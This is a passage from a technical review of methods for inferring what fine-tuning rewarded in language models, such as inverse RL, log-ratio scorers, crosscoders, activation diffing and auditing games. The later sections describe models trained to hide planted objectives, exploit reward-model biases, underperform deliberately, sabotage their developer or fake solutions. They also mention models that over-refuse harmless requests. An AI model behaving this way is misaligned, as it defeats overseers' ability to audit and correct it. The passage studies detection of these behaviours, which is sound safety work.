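Joselowitz and colleagues adapted this idea to two small language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Both had already gone through SFT on conversations chosen to be helpful and harmless. The researchers trained them with PPO to avoid text that a toxicity classifier disliked, then treated the trained models as experts. Each training pair for the scorer had a non-toxic response $o^+$ from the expert and a toxic response $o^-$ from the original model. The scorer was a single linear layer on top of the original model's internal representation of the text. With $x = \hat{R}(o^+) - \hat{R}(o^-)$, the loss was

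$$\text{loss} = 2\max(-x, 0) - \max(x, 0),$$

so ranking the toxic response higher costs twice as much as an equal lead in the right direction gains.

As written, this loss has no minimum, because once the scorer separates most pairs, multiplying all its scores by ten makes the loss ten times as negative. The main experiments therefore used a minimum margin of 5 for the smaller model and 10 for the larger, and raised the penalty factor from 2 to the same values.

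Even with bounded scores, the loss doesn't recover differences in reward. Suppose the three responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the pairs are random samples from the exact optimum and the reference model. If scores must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is lowest when A and B both score −1 and C scores 1. These scores identify the response that training made more common, but they don't distinguish B from A, even though B has a higher reward.

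### A reward or a toxicity classifier

The scorer fitted to the 70M model separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy, and the one fitted to the 410M model did so with 88.52% accuracy. The paper also reports a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.40 from a separate demonstration, in which the 70M model completed sentences such as "The cake is" with one adjective. Leaving out ties, this means the scorer ordered 70% of pairs correctly. The reward was about 0.5 for a pleasant adjective and −0.5 for a toxic one, plus random noise. If the comparison included that noise, a scorer that separated the two classes perfectly would have had a tau of only about 0.5.

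The accuracies are weak evidence that the method recovered an objective, because the researchers chose the training pairs by toxicity. If an investigator used the original model's non-toxic responses as $o^+$ and its toxic ones as $o^-$, the fit would still produce a good toxicity classifier, even though no fine-tuning had taken place. The paper also describes drawing 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences at a time from a pool of 1,500 labelled sentences for its main experiment, which weakens the evidence further because it is unclear what the fine-tuned model contributed to those pairs.

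The results for the larger model also suggest that accuracy mainly measures how well the representation captures toxicity. On a standard set of prompts, PPO cut the 70M model's probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.7%, but the 410M model's only from 23.7% to 22.2%. The 410M model's scorer was still more accurate, even though the smaller change in behaviour should have made that model harder to fit if the scorer were learning from the change. Both scorers also agreed with the toxicity labels slightly better than the training reward did, which a faithful copy of that reward would not do because it would repeat the reward's mistakes.

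In a control experiment, however, where the RL stage had hardly changed the toxicity of the outputs, the scorer fitted to the 70M model was right only 50% of the time. The fit therefore did depend on the RL outputs in that case, and it could distinguish a successful toxicity run from a failed one. But the investigators already knew that toxicity was the relevant property, and an auditor would have to find that out.

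Joselowitz and colleagues also used the fitted rewards to train new models. The new 70M model produced toxic output 6.2% of the time, close to the original RL model's 6.7%. This confirms that the fitted reward can be used to train against toxicity, as any good toxicity classifier could be.

Finer checks are less favourable. Removing an insult from one test sentence raised the training reward from 1.28 to 4.13, but raised the smaller scorer's output only from 1.37 to 1.39. In an error analysis, the scorer caught 50% of toxic test sentences and passed 99.2% of non-toxic ones. On a balanced test set, those rates give an accuracy of 74.6% instead of 84.15%, perhaps because the two calculations used different cut-offs. The scorer is also hard to interpret, because single coordinates of a network's internal representation usually have no clear meaning. The paper's argument that a linear reward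 reveals what a model promotes requires features that people can interpret.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, addresses the ambiguity of the fitted reward. It infers a probability distribution over rewards and uses the spread to flag prompts on which the inferred objective cannot be trusted. The distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, but if every pair contrasts toxic with non-toxic text, it can narrow around toxicity even if training rewarded something else.

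In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate the fit on pairs that the scorer gets wrong or finds almost equal, and report rewards that work better for retraining. This makes sense if the pair labels are correct, but it would be risky for unfiltered samples, because an exact optimum often writes the worse response. In the three-response example, the optimum's response has a lower reward than the reference model's in about 15% of pairs, and the fit would treat a scorer that ranks those pairs correctly as wrong.

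### Picking out the fine-tuned model's response

An auditor can keep every sampled response and label it only with the model that produced it, rather than choosing pairs by toxicity. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this in *IR³*. For each prompt, they take one response from the fine-tuned model and $K$ from the reference model, shuffle them, and train a scorer to pick out the fine-tuned model's response. The scorer gives each candidate a score $s(y)$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

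The ideal scorer follows from Bayes' rule. Before anyone reads the candidates, each is equally likely to be the fine-tuned model's. If candidate $i$ is the one, the probability of seeing this set is $\pi(y_i)$ times the product of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)$ over the other candidates. Dividing by the product of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over all the candidates, which is the same for every $i$, leaves

$$P(i \text{ is the fine-tuned response}) = \frac{\pi(y_i)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}{\sum_j \pi(y_j)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}.$$

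The scorer's own probability is $e^{s(y_i)} / \sum_j e^{s(y_j)}$. Its loss is lowest when the two agree for every possible set of candidates, which requires

$$s(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c,$$

where $c$ can differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the optimum is 0.358 times as likely as the reference to write A and 2.65 times as likely to write C. If the candidates are one A and one C, the C came from the optimum with probability 0.88. This is the logistic function of 2, the true difference in reward.

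The method estimates the log-ratio from samples alone. Treating the score as a reward still requires assuming that the fine-tuned model is optimal, and recovering the reward's scale also requires knowing $\beta$.

Estimating a log-ratio from samples works best when the models are hard to tell apart. If two responses differ by 10 in log-ratio, a scorer that estimates the difference as 8 has an average loss on that pair only about 0.0002 higher than one that estimates it correctly. Responses of several hundred words can easily differ by 10. So once the scorer has learned one reliable sign of the fine-tuned model, such as a habitual opening phrase, learning what else changed barely reduces its loss.

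### How closely the scores matched known rewards

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B models trained against five published reward models, so they could compare the scorer with the training reward. The five rank correlations between them ranged from 0.81 to 0.89 and averaged about 0.86. The abstract gives the highest. The scorer and the training reward ranked pairs of responses the same way 84% to 88% of the time. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 training examples to 0.89 with 50,000, then levelled off. Using more than four reference responses per prompt hardly helped.

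These figures are much better evidence than accuracy on toxicity labels, since the researchers compared the scorer with the reward used in training. But if the correlation pools responses to different prompts, it partly depends on the constant $c$, which the training examples do not determine. The paper also does not compare the scorer with the log-ratio, which the researchers could have computed for these open models. That comparison would have separated errors in the fit from errors caused by unfinished training.

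The researchers then trained new policies from the same reference model, using the same PPO settings but the recovered reward. The table compares these policies with two ways of copying the fine-tuned model directly. For the DPO run, they used the fine-tuned model's responses as preferred and the reference model's as rejected.

| Policy | KL divergence from the fine-tuned model | Training reward | Win rate against the fine-tuned model |
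|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.0458 | 2.15 | 18.2% |
| SFT on the fine-tuned model's responses | 0.0442 | 3.78 | 38.5% |
| PPO on the recovered reward | 0.024 | 4.41 | 48.1% |
| DPO | 0.018 | 4.52 | 49.6% |
| Fine-tuned model | 0 | 4.55 | 50% |

Retraining recovered 94% of the gain in reward but removed only about half of the divergence. These divergence figures must be per token, because two models with a divergence of 0.0458 over whole responses would be so similar that the win rate could not fall below about 35%. The remaining divergence of 0.024 per token is therefore larger than it looks, adding up to nearly 5 over a 200-token response.

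Retraining with the recovered reward is a harder test than correlation because PPO will exploit a scorer's mistakes. But the recovered reward can pass this test without being the original, since different rewards can have the same best policy. DPO did better on every measure without producing a separate reward, so good imitation doesn't by itself make a recovered objective informative.

### Turning the score into readable features

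To interpret the scorer, Beigi and colleagues use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active features from a large learned set. The scorer's last layer is linear, so its output is approximately a sum in which each active feature adds or subtracts a known amount. These features belong to the scorer, which may identify fine-tuned text by signs that play no part in how the fine-tuned model works.

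The method uses known examples of *reward hacking*, meaning behaviour that earns reward without being what the developers wanted, to identify features that are signs of it. It needs roughly 100 to 500 examples of the hack, and flags a feature if its average contribution on them differs from its usual contribution by more than two standard deviations. GPT-4o then summarises the passages that activate the feature most.

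For a model that had learned to write long answers, this procedure flagged 22 features, which fell into groups such as restatement, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For a model that refused too often, it flagged 19. The flagged features separated hacked from ordinary responses with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings. In the long-answer setting, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.79.

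Further training that penalised the flagged features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, without reducing refusals of harmful ones. This is good evidence that the features track the unwanted behaviour. The paper says its method finds the patterns without being told what to look for, but the hacked examples provide that information. In its limitations section, the paper acknowledges that needing examples makes the method less useful for unanticipated hacks. An auditor without examples can still list the features that raise the score most on the fine-tuned model's responses, but must judge for themselves which are legitimate.

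### Inferring the reward from a series of updates

Both kinds of scorer compare a finished model with its starting point. An investigator who also has intermediate checkpoints can make an assumption about how each update was made instead of assuming that training reached its optimum. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) assumes that each update changes the policy's weights in the direction that most increases expected reward.

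As in maximum-margin fitting, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\omega$. For each feature, the investigator works out how the policy's weights would change if that feature alone were the reward. These gradients form the columns of a matrix $G_t$ for checkpoint $t$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the predicted change between one checkpoint and the next is $\alpha_t G_t \omega$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. If $\Delta_t$ is the actual change, the method chooses the $\omega$ that minimises

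$$\sum_t \left\| \Delta_t - \alpha_t G_t \omega \right\|^2.$$

This is ordinary least squares, and its solution is

$$\hat{\omega} = \left(\sum_t \alpha_t^2 G_t^\top G_t\right)^{-1} \sum_t \alpha_t G_t^\top \Delta_t.$$

The inverse exists only if no feature's gradient is a linear combination of the other features' gradients. For example, if longer answers are always more polite, the method cannot distinguish a reward for length from a reward for politeness.

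Least squares corrects the distortion that a single plain-gradient update causes in the log-ratios of the three-response example. In effect, it divides the logit changes of −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26 by the responses' probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. This gives −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, so the inferred reward correctly rises by 1 from each response to the next.

The method also makes its main assumption testable. Some reward always fits a pair of checkpoints perfectly, but a reward built from the chosen features may not, because there is one equation per network weight and only one unknown per feature. If the best $\omega$ explains little of the actual change, the updates did not follow the gradient of any reward built from those features.

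### The guarantee and the experiments

In practice, the investigator estimates the gradients from sampled episodes. With $n$ episodes per checkpoint, $m$ updates, $d$ policy weights and $q$ reward features, Ramponi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error in $\hat{\omega}$ is at most of the order of

$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{dq \log(2/\delta)}{2n}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log dq}{m}} + \sqrt{dq}\right),$$

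where $M$ bounds the gradients, $\delta$ sets the confidence level, and $\lambda$ is small when the features are hard to tell apart. More updates shrink only the first term in the brackets. The rest of the error falls only with more episodes per checkpoint. A language model has billions of weights, so the bound is useful for one only if $\lambda$ is correspondingly large. It also assumes that the updates really do follow the gradient.

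The first experiments used a small grid divided into five areas with different rewards. When the observer knew the policy's weights, it could recover the reward from a single update if it had enough episodes to estimate the gradient. With only five short episodes per checkpoint, it could still recover the reward from several updates.

The observer then had to estimate the policies and step sizes as well. It first fitted a policy to the behaviour at each stage, then alternated between solving for the step sizes and the reward. Only the product of step size and reward affects the updates, so this version cannot recover the reward's scale. It still found the right relative rewards for four learning algorithms, including some that do not follow the reward gradient.

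Ramponi and colleagues also tested two simulated robots trained with PPO, using updates 10 to 20 because the earliest ones were too noisy. New agents trained on the inferred rewards performed well in both tasks, though one learned more slowly. This is encouraging for language models, which developers often train with PPO. But the observer received a short list of well-chosen features. For the hopping robot, the only two were the distance moved and the size of the action.

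A preliminary driving experiment shows that inferred reward weights can look close to the true ones despite a large error. The reward penalised crashes, delay and two kinds of rough driving. The true crash weight was 0.998 and the estimate was 0.942, and the paper calls the recovered weights quite similar to the real ones. But a crash was as bad as about 590 time steps of delay under the true reward, compared with about 24 under the inferred reward. An agent trained on the inferred reward could be far more willing to risk a crash to save time.

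### Learners seen only through their behaviour

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier research on inferring rewards from imperfect people assumed that their policies stayed fixed. A learner's policy keeps changing, so an observer may see only one episode from each version. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues address this by grouping neighbouring episodes and fitting one policy to each group. They then train a neural network to find rewards that explain the changes between successive fitted policies, so they don't need to choose features in advance. But they assume that the learner uses a simple policy-gradient algorithm with a small, known step size.

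Larger groups of episodes provide more data but mix policies that differ more. Sivakumar and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this trade-off, but it is very loose. With their settings of 15 episodes per group and a discount factor of 0.999, the bound is uninformative unless successive policies differ by less than about 0.00002 in the probability of any set of actions.

The method worked better in practice. A learner had to cross a 7 × 7 grid to a goal worth 20, through squares with penalties of 2 to 5. A new agent trained on the inferred reward found the same best route and did as well as the original learner. The first 750 of 5,000 episodes were enough to show the rough shape of the reward. Estimates varied most for squares that the learner rarely visited.

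Results also depended on the network used to imitate the learner. Agents trained on the inferred reward scored an average of 57.8 when that network had 16 hidden units, the same number as the learner, and 46.9 when it had 32. Many different weights can produce the same behaviour, so a change between two fitted networks may have nothing to do with what the learner learned. The researchers reduced this problem by starting each fit from the previous one and comparing only the last layer. Separating real changes from imitation errors would be much harder for a large language model available only as a service.

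### Obstacles in language-model training

Nobody appears to have applied the least-squares method to a language model's weight updates, although this is possible for an open model with intermediate checkpoints. For each candidate feature, such as length or the number of apologies, the investigator would sample responses from a checkpoint and compute the gradient as if that feature were the reward. They would then look for the combination of gradients that best matched the actual change in the weights. Ordinary training practices would violate the method's assumptions in several ways.

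**Adaptive optimisers.** Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which divide each weight's gradient by an estimate of its typical size. On the first update, this leaves only the gradient's sign. In the three-response example, Adam would lower A's logit and raise B's and C's by equal amounts. A least-squares fit would then make the reward difference between A and B 4.4 times as large as the difference between B and C. Later updates also include momentum from earlier gradients. An investigator could correct for both effects with the optimiser's saved state, but developers rarely release it.

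Once PPO's clip takes effect on a token, that token's reward stops affecting the rest of the update, so the fit would understate whatever made such tokens change quickly. Developers often also cap the overall size of the gradient, which is harmless when a single update separates the checkpoints, because the method can treat the capped update as a smaller step.

**Mixed training data.** The gradients depend on which prompts the developers used, so an investigator who samples different prompts will compute the wrong gradients. If a batch combines mathematics marked by a verifier with chat scored by a reward model, a single set of weights may fit neither. Supervised examples in the batch add their own update, which least squares will attribute to whichever features produce similar updates. An investigator who knows about an extra term, such as a KL penalty, can give it its own column in the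 regression. The fitted coefficient for the KL penalty then estimates $-\beta$ on the same scale as the reward.

Released checkpoints may also be hundreds of updates apart. The change between them then reflects gradients at many intermediate policies that the investigator never sees.

Training can change a model systematically even when the reward contains no information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B to study the gains that language models make when trained with random rewards. A random reward favours no response, so its expected gradient is zero and the gains cannot come from following it. An investigator who assumed that every update followed the reward might conclude from the gains that the developers had rewarded correct answers.

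### Fitting values at successive checkpoints

The closest existing work on language models fits a reward to each checkpoint's answers instead of to the updates. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of polite speech from cognitive science. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars, and the language model chooses one of eight phrases for the speaker to say. In the cognitive model, a phrase's probability grows exponentially with a weighted sum of three values: giving accurate information, making the listener feel good, and appearing to strike a particular balance between the two.

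The researchers fitted these weights at evenly spaced checkpoints in eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models, two preference datasets, and two training algorithms (DPO and PPO). The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, so an investigator would want early checkpoints. For simulated robots, however, the earliest updates were too noisy to use.

Training on UltraFeedback, a dataset designed to promote truthfulness and following instructions, led to a higher weight on information, and training on a dataset that emphasises harmlessness led to a higher weight on the listener's feelings. These differences match the datasets' aims, which is some evidence that the fitted weights respond to the training objective. But the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the dataset. The fitted weights at any one checkpoint reflect everything that shaped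 the model, so an investigator has to compare them with the starting model's fitted weights to learn what fine-tuning rewarded.

This approach treats each checkpoint as if it chose phrases with probability proportional to the exponential of their value, so it still assumes a form of optimality at every stage. The weights are easy to interpret because Murthy and colleagues chose the three values in advance. If training had rewarded something else, such as short answers, it would have appeared in the fit only as a change in those three values, or not at all.

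## Comparing model internals and testing on planted objectives

Model diffing, the comparison of two checkpoints, does not assume that the trained model is optimal, because an investigator can measure how the checkpoints differ whether training finished, stopped early or went wrong. Besides log-ratios, the investigator can compare *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token.

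The investigator needs further evidence to learn what a change was for. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with a version fine-tuned to assume that its user is a woman, using two methods that need only the models' written answers. Both found that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but neither found the assumption about gender. The differences were real side effects of the fine-tuning, but an investigator who assumed every difference was intended would have concluded that the developers wanted short answers.

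### How a crosscoder works

A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, extends the sparse autoencoder from one model to two, learning a single set of features for both.

The researcher first runs both models on the same text and records their activations at one layer. An encoder then turns each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Finally, two decoders rebuild the two models' activations from that one list. For a text $x$ with feature strengths $f_j(x)$, the rebuilt activations are

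$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature $j$ has one strength but two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and each $b$ is a constant. Training makes the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while keeping few features active.

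Researchers compare the lengths of the feature's two directions. Both have some length if both models represent the concept, but if only the chat model does, the base decoder's direction should shrink to zero because the feature doesn't help reconstruct the base model's activations. Researchers interpret such a "chat-only" feature by reading the texts that activate it most. They also *steer* the model by adding the feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, and observe how the text changes.

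### Shared features that look new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the base model may have a concept even when its direction for that concept has zero length. The original crosscoder keeps features sparse with an L1 penalty, which multiplies each feature's strength by the combined length of its two directions. This penalty can produce two artefacts.

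In *complete shrinkage*, the penalty removes a weak base direction. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the chat model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, the feature's strength is 1, and each unit of length adds a penalty of 0.5. The crosscoder minimises the squared error plus the penalty, so it gives the chat direction a length of 0.75. For the base model, any length above zero adds more penalty than it reduces the squared error, so the length is zero. The crosscoder then classifies the concept as chat-only, although it contributes a fifth as much to the base model's activation as to the chat model's.

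In *latent decoupling*, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 incurs the same penalty as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with one direction of length 1 each, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

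A test called Latent Scaling detects both artefacts. It finds the multiple of a supposedly chat-only feature's chat direction that best fits the base model's activations, then does the same for the chat model's activations. The ratio of the first multiple to the second is near 0 for a concept that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both models have equally. In the shrinkage example it is 0.2. Repeating the test on the rebuilt base activations and on the leftover error shows which artefact is present, because a shrunken concept appears in the error and a decoupled one in the rebuilt activations.

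The proposed fix replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text and sets the rest to zero. Because BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, it doesn't push weak directions to zero. It also discourages decoupling, since two separate features use two of the limited places where a shared feature would use one.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base and chat models. Most of the 3,176 features that the L1 version labelled chat-only failed Latent Scaling. The BatchTopK version labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of them passed, and many had a clear meaning. One responded strongly to the question "When were you scared?" and much less to "When are people scared?", and others responded to false statements by the user or to particular kinds of harmful request. About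 40% were active mainly on the markers that separate turns in a chat, so an auditor who compares two models only on plain text could miss them.

The researchers also tested whether the features affect behaviour. They added chat features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. In the BatchTopK version, they ranked 3,176 features by how much longer the chat direction was than the base direction. Over the first nine tokens measured, adding the top half of the features removed 50% of the divergence, and adding the bottom half removed 6%. In the L1 version, the same ranking did not identify the features that most reduced the divergence.

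Even the full set of features removed only 59% of the divergence over whole responses, and the part of the activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference in behaviour as those features did. Finding no feature for an objective is therefore weak evidence that training had no such objective. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the model now uses in new situations.

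### Small changes and unrelated models

Crosscoders have trouble with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model in one limited respect. Such changes are rare and small, so the crosscoder rebuilds activations more accurately by spending its few active features on common concepts. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term that rewards the crosscoder for predicting the difference between the two models' activations:

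$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\| (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - (W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}})\, z_\Delta \right\|^2.$$

Here $W^{\text{ft}}$ and $W^{\text{base}}$ are the decoders, and $z_\Delta$ holds the strengths of the 80% of features that the method sets aside for differences. The other 20%, reserved for shared concepts, cannot contribute to this prediction. To make the differences larger, the researchers also ran both models on 200,000 prompts with answers, half written by the original model and half by the fine-tuned one.

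Researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models of 1 to 9 billion parameters with planted false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a love of cats. For each model, they examined the three features that ranked as most exclusive to either the original or the fine-tuned version. A method succeeded if steering with a feature changed the model's behaviour as expected and the texts that activated the feature matched the fine-tuning. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, an earlier variant on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Steering the original models with the same features often produced the planted behaviour too, which suggests that fine-tuning had activated an existing tendency.

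The researchers knew what they were looking for when they judged these successes. By default, they also included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training, although they report similar results without it. In a comparison less dependent on knowing the answer, GPT-5.2 inferred each objective from five texts and two steered responses. The crosscoder method scored about as well as a simpler method that averages activation differences, except on the love of cats, where the simpler method did better.

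Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models from different developers. Their crosscoder reserves some features for each model and doesn't use them to reconstruct the other model's activations. They paired Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen3. In Qwen they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Steering Llama with a translated version of the feature had almost no effect. In GPT-OSS they unexpectedly found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

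Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to find candidates for further testing, because most of the supposedly exclusive features did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Results also varied across five runs with different settings or random seeds. All five found the party feature, four found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and two or three found narrower features about Taiwan, Hong Kong or Chinese lending.

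The comparison doesn't establish where the features came from. Qwen's party feature might reflect deliberate training or simply the text it learned from. As with Llama and Gemma, there is no training reward to recover. This version may be less useful for comparing two checkpoints of one model, since it worked poorly on such pairs in preliminary tests.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

The average difference between a model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning can be enough to identify the fine-tuning objective. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference in middle-layer activations across the texts. They inserted this average into a prompt that makes the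 model name a related word, and they also used it for steering. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and the steered model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

The researchers gave these activation results to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the planted objectives of 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad objective for 91% of them and its details for 30%. An agent without the activation results identified the broad objective for 39% and the details for 1%, even with 50 questions.

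The researchers take this as a warning about the test models, although it looks like good news for auditors. They suspect overfitting, because a model trained only on texts about baking can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of each fine-tuned model's activations that represented its training topic with the same part of the original model's activations. All three models tested then predicted the fine-tuning data worse, and two predicted ordinary web text better.

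Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average scores fell below the level for identifying the topic. Mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in the Llama model, which may explain part of that drop. Ordinary chat training left few or no readable traces. A method that reliably finds a planted cake fact may therefore find nothing in a checkpoint trained on a normal mixture of data and rewards.

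*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with diluted training. Its method compares the two models' logits on about 1,000 ordinary texts. It lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. At any given position, each token's logit difference equals its log-ratio plus the same constant, so both measures put the tokens in the same order. Counting over many texts also removes tokens that rise only occasionally. The method found more relevant tokens than activation averages did at every dilution tested, up to two ordinary texts for each fine-tuning text.

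### Checking an inferred objective

An investigator can test a suggested objective on prompts that weren't used to find it, whichever method suggested it. Kempf and colleagues used their methods to form hypotheses from 1,000 prompts written by real users, then tested them on 500 others. They report how often a hypothesis applies and, when it does, how often it picks out the right model. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the hypothesis that it gives harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the new prompts but was right every time. Reporting the two numbers separately shows when a change is rare but reliable. Another language model produces these scores, so it helps to measure the behaviour directly where possible. When the methods suggested that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the researchers counted them and found that the share of answers with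 tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

New prompts are most informative when rival objectives predict different answers. If training rewarded thoroughness, a model should write more about a difficult medical question but not about the capital of France, whereas a model rewarded for length should pad both answers. Passing such a test, like passing the retraining check in *IR³*, is better evidence for a description of the model's behaviour than for a claim about the developers' code.

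Changing the reference model shows when a difference arose. If a feature stands out against the pretrained model but not against the SFT checkpoint, SFT probably introduced it, so the investigator should not attribute it to the RL reward. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* changes the reference for ten planted models from the chat model to the pretrained model, so that the difference also includes all of the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, which shows how strongly the narrow training dominated the difference. For an ordinary model, the result will probably depend more on the reference.

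As a negative control, Kassem and colleagues ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where there was no reward to find. Every feature reserved for differences scored between 0.492 and 0.506, on a scale where 0.5 means that the feature's two directions are equally long. This is a useful check for programming errors, but it is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on the same text.

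A harder control compares two models whose differences come from training without a reward, such as a checkpoint and a copy trained further on ordinary web text. A copy trained on random rewards is even closer to the real case, because the training algorithm is the same although the reward carries no information. If the method produces an equally convincing objective for the control pair, its result for the real pair deserves little trust. This check is especially important for log-ratios, because they yield an implicit reward for the control pair too.

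An investigator who has found an internal feature can also suppress it to test whether it causes a behaviour. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes this test on a Mistral and a Qwen model, each trained to promote a fictional dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's epicycles or to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Suppressing the features linked to each objective reduced the planted behaviour from 100% to zero, and the behaviour stayed absent on control prompts. Such a result shows that the features cause the behaviour, but not why training strengthened them.

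None of these checks measures how often a method gets the right answer. To measure that, researchers need models whose objective they know because they planted it.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one group plants an objective in a model and another tries to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, researchers trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models favour, for example that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. They then trained it to hide its objective, which was to exploit these supposed preferences. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams detected the objective. Kocher and colleagues report that tens of hours of work were not enough for every team. The auditors' techniques included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue plain text outside the chat format. Both can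 reveal things that the model has learned to hide as an assistant.

Kocher and colleagues later applied Diff Mining to an open replication of this model based on Llama 3.3 70B. One pass over ordinary text produced tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, including "chocolate", "Kotlin" and the names of several chemical elements. The most frequent tokens were versions of "AI", which fits the common theme. Other texts revealed other beliefs. For example, Spanish text produced colour words, and the model had learned that reward models favour such words in Spanish answers.

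The researchers matched the tokens to a known list of the model's beliefs, which is much easier than the auditors' task. Someone who sees "Kotlin" knows that the programming language matters, but still has to discover the model's belief that reward models give lower scores to Kotlin code with nullable types. An auditor could use the tokens to decide what to ask about, but would then have to vary one detail at a time.

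Another 2025 game was harder for the auditors. Two of its five models deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and three were harmless. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

Human auditors cannot repeat a game once they know the answer, so researchers have begun to use AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a later test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person and an automated agent audited models together. The pair identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model that hides its aims. Two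 harmless models are also too few to measure false alarms, since an audit that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

### Which tools helped in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger set of tests, AuditBench, which consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers trained four models to have each behaviour, two on example conversations and two on documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples.

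An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and it could chat with the model in every run. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. In the table, a "helper" is another language model that writes many varied inputs for the tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with helper | 58.0% |
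| Writing the user's messages, with helper | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated auditor, Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

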